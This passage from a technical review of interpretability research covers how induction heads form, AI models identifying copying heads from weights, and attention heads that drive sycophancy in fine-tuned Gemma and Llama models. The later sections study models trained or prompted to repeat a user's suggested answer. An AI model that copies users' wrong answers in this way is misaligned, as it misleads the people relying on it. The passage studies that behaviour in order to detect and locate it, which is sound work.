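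They concluded that the delay comes from three parts that have to develop together: the previous-token record, the match between query and key, and the copying. Which part takes longest depends on the data. More image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels slowed the copying but not the matching.

This helps explain the experiment in which Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the previous token's key. The mixing gave the induction head a usable record of the previous token directly, much as clamping the whole first layer does here. Giving the previous-token head a perfect attention pattern alone is less useful, because that head still has to learn what to write.

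The finished models also had several previous-token heads and several induction heads. Although the strongest induction head could reach 98% accuracy by itself, removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1% because the other induction heads could together replace it. Each of three previous-token heads could support above-chance accuracy in at least one of the strongest induction heads, so the two kinds of head had no fixed pairing.

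When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one second-layer head active, every model eventually solved the task, but more slowly. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if the final model doesn't need them all. These results come from a small, artificial task with fixed-length sequences, and the timing in a language model could depend on other parts of the network.

### A theory of how the previous-token head forms

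*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of the first step. The paper uses "copy head" to mean the previous-token head of an induction circuit, which copies the preceding token into each position. Its model has one layer with one head, and the task is to output the token before each position.

The theory asks which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights. Two patterns compete. The head can attend evenly to all $L$ tokens or only to the preceding one. With softmax attention, the possible mixtures are

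$$G=(1-w)\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+w\,G^*,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, $G^*$ puts all the attention on the preceding token, and $w$ runs from 0 to 1. To produce a given mixture, the score of the preceding token must exceed the other scores by

$$g=\log\frac{1+(L-1)w}{1-w}.$$

The preference for small weights adds a penalty that grows with $g^2$. But when there are many tokens, a small gap puts little attention on the preceding token. With $L=25$, a gap of 1 gives that token only 10% of the attention, a gap of 3 gives it 46%, and a gap of 5 gives it 86%. The head therefore incurs a penalty well before most of its attention is on the preceding token.

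With little training data, attending evenly is the better solution. As the data grows, predicting the answers correctly matters more relative to keeping the weights small. At some point the copying pattern becomes better, and because mixtures of the two patterns are still worse than either, the best solution jumps from even attention to copying. A useful gap is roughly $\log L$, and the theoretical estimate of the number of training sequences needed grows approximately as $L\log^2 L$.

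Networks trained with an ordinary optimiser closely matched this prediction, and their loss dropped sharply at about 300 training sequences. Lavie and colleagues also studied linear attention, which has no softmax. With linear attention, the head first learned to attend evenly and then shifted gradually towards the preceding token. Whether the change is abrupt therefore depends on the form of attention as well as on the task.

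To simplify the problem, the theory assumes that the training data gives the correct output at every position, that the tokens are independent of one another, and that the head can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It also assumes a very wide network and strong regularisation. For linear attention, the comparison includes only the training runs that reached the best solution.

The jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, whereas Singh and colleagues observed a sudden change during training on fixed data. Both explanations can be right, because one head may switch abruptly between attention patterns as data is added, and several parts that learn smoothly on their own may produce an abrupt improvement when they depend on one another. Lavie and colleagues suggest extending their theory to a two-layer model with a causal mask, which would show whether the previous-token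 head still jumps when the information it writes is useful only to a later induction head.

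## Finding copying heads from the weights alone

Wang used his communication map to link GPT-2 small's induction heads to a previous-token head without running the model, but he had already identified the induction heads by their behaviour. Finding induction heads from the weight matrices is harder. Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the task on newly trained networks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

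Both studies used three small transformers that predict text one character at a time, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on romaji (Japanese written in Latin letters). The researchers removed the embedding and unembedding matrices and provided only the four layers in between, which did not show which character was which. Kundu reports that Astra named the training language correctly in both attempts on each model and listed exactly the copying heads that Takehi and colleagues had measured. However, the post states no grading rules, and most of its tests had only one to four attempts. Kundu wrote the grading rules in advance and ran five attempts per model.

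### Reading heads without embeddings

Kundu's models have four layers of six heads and a residual stream of 384 dimensions. Claude received about 7.1 million weights as numerical arrays and could analyse them in a Python session with up to 40 tool calls. The prompt explained what induction heads and previous-token heads do and asked for a list of each, but suggested no method. Either list could be empty. The rules forbade running the network or any part of it on any input, even random vectors. An audit of the transcripts found no violations.

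In all 15 runs, Claude computed the QK and OV circuits of every head and examined their spectra. It separated the directions that carry characters from those that carry positions, and compared composition scores for pairs of heads with scores for random matrices. This is largely the method of Elhage and colleagues, which Claude probably knew from its training data. Claude used the term "K-composition", which did not appear in the prompt.

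Part of this method works without embeddings. The matching table for an induction head and a previous-token head $p$ is $W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W^p_{OV}W_E$, and its middle product, $W_{QK}W^p_{OV}$, uses only the layers Claude had. But the table that shows copying, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, needs both missing matrices, $W_U$ and $W_E$. Without them, Claude could examine the spectrum of $W_{OV}$ but could not tell whether attending to a character raises that character's logit.

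Kundu's ground truth doesn't test this either, because it measures only attention on repeated random characters. The experiment therefore shows how well Claude can find heads with the attention pattern of induction, but not whether those heads also copy.

The missing position embeddings cause another problem. Suppose the vector for position $j$ is a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta j,\sin\theta j)$, and a head's QK circuit rotates it by an angle $\varphi$. The attention score is then

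$$\cos\bigl(\theta(i-j)-\varphi\bigr),$$

which is highest at a distance of $\varphi/\theta$. The eigenvalues of the QK circuit give $\varphi$, but $\theta$ depends on the position embeddings. If one head has twice the angle of another, it attends twice as far back, but the distances could be one and two characters or two and four. Claude analysed the first-layer heads as rotations of this kind, and in the Python model it had to guess which of them attended to the immediately preceding character.

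### Which heads Claude named

Kundu counted a head as an induction head or a previous-token head if its measured score was at least 0.3. Layer 3 is the last of the four layers.

| Training text | Measured induction head | Most frequent answer | Measured previous-token heads | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 (score 0.52) | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 (5 of 5 runs) | 0.3, 2.0 | 0.3 (3 of 5 runs) |
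| Romaji | 3.2 (score 0.36) | 3.2 (5 of 5 runs) | 0.2 | 0.2 (5 of 5 runs) |
| English | 3.3 (score 0.57) | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 (3 of 5 runs) | 0.0 | 0.0 (4 of 5 runs) |

Claude named the measured induction head in all 15 runs. In every run, each head it named had a higher induction score than every head it left out. Guessing that induction heads are in the last layer would not be enough for this. If someone picked four heads at random from layer 3 of the Python model, one from the romaji model and three from the English model, the chance of getting the top-scoring heads in all three would be 1 in 1,800.

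Claude gave the same answer every time for two of the models, so the repeated runs add less evidence than you might expect from their number. None of the 15 runs used an untrained model, so we don't know how many heads Claude would name if there were none to find.

Claude ranked the heads correctly but often named too many. The mean F1 score for induction heads was 0.70. F1 combines precision, the share of named heads that are correct, with recall, the share of correct heads that Claude named:

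$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the Python model, naming four heads when only one passes the threshold gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. The most frequent English answer has an F1 of 0.5. For the mean to be 0.70, the other two English runs must have named only head 3.3.

This is worse than the exact lists Kundu reports for Astra, but the tasks were not equally difficult. The original Python model had three copying heads above its threshold, so a list of four heads that included all three would have had a precision of 0.75.

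Claude did much worse at identifying the training language. It answered "English" in every run, with a stated confidence of 0.3–0.4. Its own analysis had estimated that the Python model's text frequently used about 75–100 different characters, compared with only 26–38 for the other two models. This was a useful clue because source code regularly uses many symbols that are rare in prose, but Claude decided that the Python model's character frequencies did not look like source code. Kundu's rules required success on both the heads and the language, so the overall verdict was a partial replication.

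### How the test characters change the answer

The correct answers depend on the text Kundu used to measure the heads. When the test drew all characters with equal probability, no head in the romaji or English model reached the threshold of 0.3. Kundu therefore decided, before Claude's first run, to draw characters at their training-text frequencies. With equal probabilities, the correct list for these two models would have been empty, and Claude's answers would have been wrong even though the weights were the same.

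A likely reason is that most of the 291 characters in the English model's vocabulary must be rare in Wikipedia articles. When all characters are equally likely, the test consists largely of characters the model seldom saw in training, and earlier layers may not produce a good matching signal for them.

Sampling by frequency also has a disadvantage, because common characters occur many times within one random block. Suppose a block of 128 characters, the longest that fits twice into the models' context, uses 26 letters and a space equally often. In the second copy, the current character has appeared between six and seven times before, on average. A head that matches one character perfectly and divides its attention among the characters that followed that character's earlier occurrences would therefore score only about 0.16. A shorter block gives a higher score because it has fewer competing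 matches.

The extra heads that Claude named in the Python and English models had scores of 0.03 to 0.19. Some of them could therefore be working induction heads that match a single character, while the heads above the threshold match several characters in a row. A simple test would use a block of common characters in which none occurs twice, so that a single character is enough to find the right position.

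### What the extra heads might be

If the extra heads still score low on such a block, their weights might be suitable but the matching signal they receive might be too weak. Or Claude might have misread the weights, because the product of two matrices can look like a match even if the model never uses it that way.

Kundu's measured scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but tests on the full models can. A researcher could record the vectors at the correct position and break down each head's attention score by source, as Catruna and Radoi did. If the term from the previous-token head favours the correct position but other terms outweigh it, the head being tested is an inactive matcher. The researcher could confirm this by gradually strengthening only that term in the keys and checking whether attention moves to the correct position.

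If the head responds to a signal as strong as one the model produces on some other text, it can act as an induction head there. If it responds only to a signal ten times stronger than any in a large sample, its weights would allow this, but it probably never happens in practice. If it doesn't respond even to that signal, Claude misread the weights. If the head does respond, the embedding and unembedding can show whether it copies what it attends to.

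Several heads may also implement the mechanism together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple parts, training the split so that any given text needs as few parts as possible. In the attention layers, these parts typically span several heads. If this is also true of Kundu's Python model, heads 3.0, 3.4 and 3.5 could each carry a small part of the mechanism that is strongest in 3.1. Removing these three heads together while keeping 3.1 would show how much they contribute.

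### Directions that the data rarely uses

We can misread a weight matrix by giving too much importance to directions that rarely occur in its input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that even large weights have no effect on a text if they read from directions orthogonal to the model's activations.

Suppose an OV circuit multiplies one direction by 10 and another by −1. The eigenvalue statistic is $(10-1)/(10+1)$, or 0.82, which suggests a copying head. But if the head's inputs typically have a size of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the outputs are 0.1 and −1, so the head mostly suppresses on this data.

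The paper's remedy for comparing heads is to weight their OV matrices by how the activations vary. One way to write such a comparison uses the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}]$, which records how strongly the input vectors $x$ occupy each direction. For two OV matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$\operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma B^{\top})=\mathbb E\bigl[(Ax)^{\top}(Bx)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the average dot product of the two heads' outputs on the same inputs. Dividing by the typical lengths of the outputs gives a similarity between −1 and 1. Without $\Sigma$, the calculation treats every direction of the residual stream as equally common.

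Estimating $\Sigma$ requires running the model on text, so Claude could not use this correction.

### Interference weights

A large weight can also be a by-product of compression. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, studies a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The table of direct connections from each input token to each output logit has almost 17 million entries, but the model computes them from two matrices with about 2 million weights in total. Training can't set each entry independently, so strengthening a useful connection also changes others.

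The note defines interference weights as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In one example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token. This pair never occurs in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the model usually outweigh its effect.

To find such cases, the researchers measure how much each weight affects the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness:

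$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\bigr].$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ lists the model's probabilities. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20%. The smaller weight has about 40,000 times the effect of the larger one. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has roughly a thousandth of the effect of the most effective weights from the same token.

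The researchers also measured how the loss changed when they removed a weight, because effectiveness doesn't show whether the weight improves predictions. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but some weights with a large effect were harmful.

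Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favoured the expected characters and improved predictions. For a line-break feature, large weights mostly cancelled. The position information reaching it directly and through attention added up to a nearly constant value, although the feature appeared to depend strongly on position.

These examples come from connections to logits and features, but the note finds similar patterns in the QK weights, which determine attention. One of Claude's extra heads may therefore read what a previous-token head writes only because they share a crowded residual stream.

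Comparing composition scores with those of random matrices only partly addresses this problem. Wang found that most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small differ from a random baseline, so a score above chance doesn't prove that the model uses the connection. Measuring effectiveness does prove it, but this took about 537 million tokens of text in the Anthropic model.

### Single heads and pairs of heads

Kundu's result appears to conflict with Li's work on larger models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* concludes that measures of static weights cannot single out induction heads, because the properties that distinguish these heads depend on the input. The evidence about weights comes from a companion paper, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026), which analyses the QK circuits of seven models with up to 8 billion parameters.

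Li splits each QK circuit into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$W_{QK}=S+N,\qquad S=\tfrac12\bigl(W_{QK}+W_{QK}^{\top}\bigr),\qquad N=\tfrac12\bigl(W_{QK}-W_{QK}^{\top}\bigr).$$

The symmetric part gives the same score when the current and earlier vectors are swapped, as we would expect for a head that matches similar content. The antisymmetric part changes sign, so it can distinguish before from after. For a random matrix, the ratio $\lVert N\rVert_F/\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F$ is about 0.71.

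In GPT-2 small, this ratio correlated at +0.47 with the previous-token score, −0.50 with the induction score and −0.59 with attention to earlier copies of the current token. Induction heads and heads that attend to earlier copies therefore look alike on this measure, although they attend to adjacent positions. Li had predicted the opposite result for induction heads. The proposed explanation is that an induction head compares content that a previous-token head has already moved, so its own matrix need not encode direction.

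However, this explanation doesn't require the matrix to be symmetric. Suppose a token's embedding is a unit vector $e$, and a previous-token head records that token as a unit vector $r$ at right angles to $e$. A head that attends to duplicates has $W_{QK}=ee^{\top}$, with a ratio of 0. An ideal induction head has $W_{QK}=er^{\top}$, with a ratio of 0.71, the same as a random matrix. Induction heads in GPT-2 small that are more symmetric than this suggest that the records partly overlap with the token's ordinary direction, or that the same heads also respond to duplicates.

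Pairs of heads give a much clearer result. For each of six known induction heads, three in GPT-2 small and three in Pythia-410m, Li ranked every earlier head by K-composition. The main previous-token head came first all six times, among 60 to 176 candidates. The ranking works because $W_{QK}W^p_{OV}$ contains the directions that the previous-token head writes. The QK circuit alone does not identify these directions.

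This therefore doesn't really conflict with Kundu's result. Li's summary measures describe each head separately, whereas Claude also compared heads with one another. Claude's task was harder because it did not know any of the induction heads in advance, but easier because each model had only 24 heads. Although the input determines when an induction head is active, one can still recognise the head's connections in the weights.

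Ranking all the earlier heads might also have helped Claude find head 2.0 in the Python model. This was the model's strongest previous-token head, with a score of 0.66. Claude never named it because its analysis had concluded that such heads must be in layer 0. That conclusion does not hold in larger models. The previous-token heads in Li's ranking are in layer 4 of GPT-2 small and layer 5 of Pythia-410m. In Llama-3-8B, the highest-scoring previous-token head is in layer 0, but Li found that induction depends much more on one in layer 14.

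Single-head measures may still help narrow down the candidates. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) proposes that a QK spectrum dominated by a few directions fits heads that search the whole text for relevant content, while an even spectrum fits heads that attend mostly to sinks and recent tokens. Induction heads search the text for a match, but other kinds of head do too, so the spectrum alone wouldn't be enough to identify an induction head.

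### Induction without the usual signature

A search for typical weight patterns can also miss heads that do the same job in another way, so a measure that works for one model design can be misleading for another. Li found that the strongest previous-token heads have strongly rotational QK circuits in models with rotary position embeddings, but not in models that add position vectors to the residual stream or adjust attention scores by distance.

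To test whether these patterns are necessary, Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that discouraged them. In models with learned position vectors, induction normally formed after 600 training steps, but took 1,740 on average when the penalty forced the QK circuits to be symmetric. These models eventually performed just as well. In models with rotary embeddings, induction formed about 40% later when Li suppressed the part of the attention score that distinguishes earlier positions from later ones. These models still developed a previous-token head, whose attention pattern was unusual but peaked one position back.

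The signature doesn't predict which head will become a previous-token head during training, either. In Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m, the eventual previous-token head ranked near the bottom on Li's rotational measure at step 512, when its previous-token score was 0.37. By step 1,000, that score had reached 0.95 and the head ranked in the top tenth on Li's measure.

Even heads with the same function can depend on different parts of their weights. When Li removed the antisymmetric part of GPT-2 small's induction head 5.1, the loss on repeated tokens rose from 0.21 to 1.77. The same change to induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 raised it by only about 0.03. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads would be affected.

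## Two fine-tuned versions of one model, of which one copies the user's answer

Fine-tuning allows a more controlled comparison, because two models can start from the same weights and differ only in whether they learn to copy. Kundu trained three such pairs and again asked Claude to analyse them. In each pair, one model learned to answer questions correctly and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested, which is called sycophancy. Claude identified the sycophantic model every time, but it named different heads depending on whether it had only the weights or also had attention patterns.

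### How the pairs differ

All six models started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model with 18 layers and four attention heads per layer. The training data was mainly multiple-choice science questions, arithmetic problems and questions about capital cities. About half of the multiple-choice questions had options labelled A–D, and the rest had options labelled 1–4. Every prompt included a hesitant suggestion from the user. The two models in a pair were trained on the same questions in the same order, and only the target answers differed.

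Kundu then tested the models on 462 questions. The sycophantic models agreed with the user 100% of the time, while the honest models agreed with a wrong suggestion 16–23% of the time. The lower rate doesn't show that the honest models had learned to resist suggestions, because they got only 23–29% of the multiple-choice questions right, which is about chance, and a model that guesses evenly among four options will agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time. Each pair therefore contrasts a model that copies the user with one that doesn't, rather than with one that reasons well.

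Kundu froze the embedding matrix, which this model also uses as its unembedding, and the final normalisation. The models in a pair therefore differ only in the layers between these components. Claude had the embedding for these models, unlike for the character models, so it could compute the full OV circuit, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$.

### Two searches that named different heads

In the first phase, Claude had only the weights and the vocabulary and wasn't allowed to run the models. It couldn't tell which model was which from the size of the weight changes. It then computed each head's OV circuit and measured how strongly the head copied the answer labels compared with random sets of tokens. In one model of each pair, heads in layers 13–17 copied the labels far more strongly, and Claude concluded that this was the sycophantic one. It was right in all six runs, two per pair. Its confidence was only 0.70–0.75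 because an honest model also has to output a label.

In the second phase, Claude could also run either model up to 15 times on texts it wrote, but saw only the attention patterns. It wrote multiple-choice prompts that included a suggestion and checked where each head attended from the answer position. It made two to four calls per run and was again right in all six, with a mean confidence of 0.87.

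Kundu checked the named heads on 200 prompts that Claude had not seen. To pass, a head had to attend to the suggestion at least twice as much in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, with a difference of at least 0.10.

| Pair | Head named from the weights | Attention test | Head named from attention | Attention test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | Failed | 12.1 | Passed |
| 2 | 17.2 | Failed | 11.2 | Passed |
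| 3 | 16.3 | Failed | 12.1 | Passed |

Both runs in each phase gave the same head. From the answer position, head 12.1 attends to the question in the honest models and to the suggestion in the sycophantic ones. The heads identified from attention ranked first or second of all 72 heads by the size of this change in attention.

The late heads put about 0.08 of their attention on the suggestion in the sycophantic models and 0.01–0.03 in the honest ones. These heads easily met the first condition, but a head with 0.08 of its attention there can't exceed any other head by 0.10.

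The test is also a poor check on these heads because Claude had chosen them for what they write. Suppose a late head adds 20 logits to a label per unit of attention, and head 12.1 adds 2. The late head adds 1.6 logits to the suggested label with 0.08 of its attention on the suggestion, while head 12.1 adds only 1.3 with 0.65 of its attention there.

A late head could even copy the suggestion without attending to it. If head 12.1 has already moved the suggested label to the answer position, a head in layer 17 can read the label there by attending to its own position. Or the late heads' weights may have changed in ways that hardly affect the answers. Kundu did not ablate these heads, so we don't know which is true. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (2026) does intervene, but on a whole layer, which it selects from the weights alone. It reports that editing this layer made Gemma-4-E2B-it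 less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

### How strong the evidence is

Takehi and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from weights alone. When given attention patterns, it succeeded for all three pairs and identified head 10.2. In Kundu's first pair, head 10.2 also shows the largest difference between the two models in attention to the suggestion. The two studies fine-tuned their own copies of Gemma, so this match may mean that the pretrained head was already well suited to the role, but one match is only weak evidence.

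Claude's success doesn't show that it reads weights better than Astra does. Kundu gave Claude the embedding and the vocabulary, which made the label-copying test possible, and the original post is unclear about whether Astra had them. The training data also made the difference unusually easy to find, because a large share of the answers were one of eight labels. If users had suggested answers in ordinary sentences, the change would probably have been spread over many more tokens.

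Six correct runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the two runs on each pair were not independent. If we count pairs instead of runs, Claude was right three times out of three, which has a one in eight chance of happening by guessing.

### Changed weights or changed inputs

Kundu trained every layer between the embedding and the final normalisation, so head 12.1 may attend to the suggestion because its own query and key weights changed, or because the layers below now give it different vectors. Write $S(W,X)$ for the head's attention score at a position, where $W$ stands for its query and key weights and $X$ for its inputs. Running the two models gives $S(W^{\text{hon}},X^{\text{hon}})$ and $S(W^{\text{syc}},X^{\text{syc}})$. To separate the explanations, a researcher also needs the two mixed cases. A weight swap gives the sycophantic head the honest model's inputs, and input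 patching gives the honest head the sycophantic model's inputs.

The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Head's weights | Head's inputs | Log-odds of attending to the suggestion | Attention to the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | −4 | 1.8% |
| Sycophantic | Honest | −2 | 11.9% |
| Honest | Sycophantic | −3 | 4.7% |
| Sycophantic | Sycophantic | 0.5 | 62.2% |

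Fine-tuning raised the log-odds by 4.5. The new weights alone add 2, and the new inputs alone add 1. The remaining 1.5 appears only when both are present, which would happen if the new weights read a direction that the honest model's lower layers hardly use. The attention percentages alone would be misleading, because neither change by itself brings the attention above 12%.

If the new inputs were enough to make the honest model's head copy, its weights would already let it attend to a suggestion, and it would be inactive only because its inputs lacked the right signal. If the new weights were enough, fine-tuning would have given the head a new matching rule.

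### Running the two experiments

Gemma's design complicates the weight swap because the four heads in a layer have separate query matrices but share one key matrix and one value matrix. Copying the key matrix into the honest model would therefore change the attention of all four heads. To avoid this, a researcher can compute head 12.1's attention pattern separately, using the sycophantic model's query and key matrices and the honest model's input vectors, and then insert only that pattern into the honest model. The researcher should also swap any normalisation factors trained together with these matrices. Swapping the query and key matrices one at a time would show which of them matters.

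For input patching, the researcher runs both models on the same prompt, records the vectors entering layer 12 in the sycophantic model, and feeds them to head 12.1 in the honest one. Patching only the query input tests whether the vector at the answer position has changed, and patching only the key inputs tests whether the lower layers now mark the suggestion differently. If they do, breaking the attention score down by source, as in the masked diffusion models, can show which component writes the mark.

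Both experiments assume that the two models use the directions of the residual stream in the same way. This is likely, since they started from the same weights and share a frozen embedding, but fine-tuning could have shifted some directions. As a control, the researcher could make the same swaps between the honest models of two different pairs. Neither model copies the user's answer, so any change would show how much swapping alone disturbs the head.

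The next step is to see whether the model's answer changes. Accuracy is a poor measure because the honest models guess on multiple-choice questions. A better measure is the suggested label's logit minus the average logit of the other labels. If inserting head 12.1's new attention pattern raises this difference in the honest model, the change in attention contributes to the copying. If it doesn't, copying may also require the head's new value and output weights, or the late heads may have to process the head's output.

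The late heads need a separate test. A researcher could replace head 17.3's output in the sycophantic model with its average over other prompts, first with head 12.1 intact and then with head 12.1's output also replaced. If replacing head 17.3's output has an effect only when head 12.1 is intact, head 17.3 probably passes on information that head 12.1 has moved.

A whole-model version of the weight swap already exists. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic*, an Alignment Forum post, fine-tunes a model once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Moving the model's weights along the resulting direction can change how sycophantic it is. In Kundu's pairs, the same idea can be applied to one head by using the weights

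$$W^{\text{hon}}+\lambda\,(W^{\text{syc}}-W^{\text{hon}})$$

and raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. This would show whether the head's attention moves to the suggestion gradually or only near the end.

### Heads that carry an opinion but are not induction heads

A head can help a model repeat the user's answer without being an induction head. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user states a wrong opinion. They recorded each head's output at the last token without the opinion and inserted it into the run with the opinion. The head's effect is the share of the original preference that this restores:

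$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct label minus that of the suggested one.

This measure could also pick out heads that help produce any answer. As a control, the researchers took prompts without an opinion and swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct label. Heads from layer 17 onwards had large effects in both tests. Some earlier heads had large effects only when the prompt contained an opinion, and the researchers call these opinion heads. Patching the four strongest opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

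The researchers then measured prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both scores. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. This lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself, because ten heads chosen at random would miss all seven about 93% of the time. The copying scores of the ten opinion heads, all near zero, are more informative.

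Another experiment, in which the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of giving its name or label, supports the same conclusion. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, although the user's opinion no longer shared any words with the answer, so these heads can't simply be copying a token.

Chen and colleagues moved the heads' outputs to unrelated questions to find out what the heads write. An opinion head raised the probability of the answer suggested in its original prompt only about a fifth as much as a late answer-retrieval head did. They conclude that opinion heads mostly write a reference to one of the options, and that later heads use this reference to retrieve the answer.

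In Kundu's models, heads 11.2 and 12.1 might similarly identify the suggestion while the late heads produce the label. Both of Claude's answers would then be partly right. But these models were trained specifically to repeat suggestions, often single labels, so they may have learned to copy tokens directly. Replacing the suggested label with a description would help distinguish the two possibilities.

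Copying can't explain every kind of sycophancy, though. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Llama had no suggested answer to copy but often changed its answer anyway. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others carried information about the original correct answer, which the researchers take as a sign that these heads suppress it.

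Chen and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with the base model. The strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 after tuning and 0.051 before it. The late heads hardly changed, with averages of 0.118 and 0.117. The reason the early heads changed is as uncertain as the explanation for head 12.1, because tuning changed the lower layers as well as the heads. Also, only the tuned model received its prompts in a chat format.

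### The same weights with new inputs

In Kundu's pairs, the weights and the inputs changed together. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) kept the heads' weights fixed. It took six layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 192 heads, and trained only a small linear encoder and decoder around them to copy strings of bits. Any contribution the heads made to this task therefore came from weights learned from text.

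Bektursun scored each head on 95 English sentences by how much it attended to tokens that matched the current word. Head L26.28 ranked fourth. On the bit-copying task, setting its output to zero raised the error rate by 22 percentage points, the second-largest increase of any head. Three other heads also ranked high on both the English score and at least one of four artificial tasks. The probability of such an overlap by chance was 0.0013, or 0.013 after allowing for other scores and thresholds the study could have used.

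Neither measurement shows that L26.28 copies words in English and bits in the new task. The English score measures only attention, and it is higher when the head attends to earlier copies of the current word rather than to the tokens after them. The score is also a poor guide to which heads matter within a single layer. In a simulated robot task that used only layer 26, removing heads with higher English scores tended to do less damage.

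Patching tests more directly whether the head carries the bits. Bektursun took L26.28's activation from a run on one bit string and inserted it into a run on another. The model still got 78% of the second string's bits right, the same as without patching, and its output matched the first string no better than chance. Keeping only L26.28 and the three other named heads also reduced accuracy to chance, so the task depends on many heads.

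Setting the head's output to zero probably did damage because it removed something the head writes for every string, such as a constant vector or information about position. Mean ablation at each position would test this. If it left the error rate unchanged, the bit-copying result would show that the model depends on the head's average output, but not that the head copies bits.
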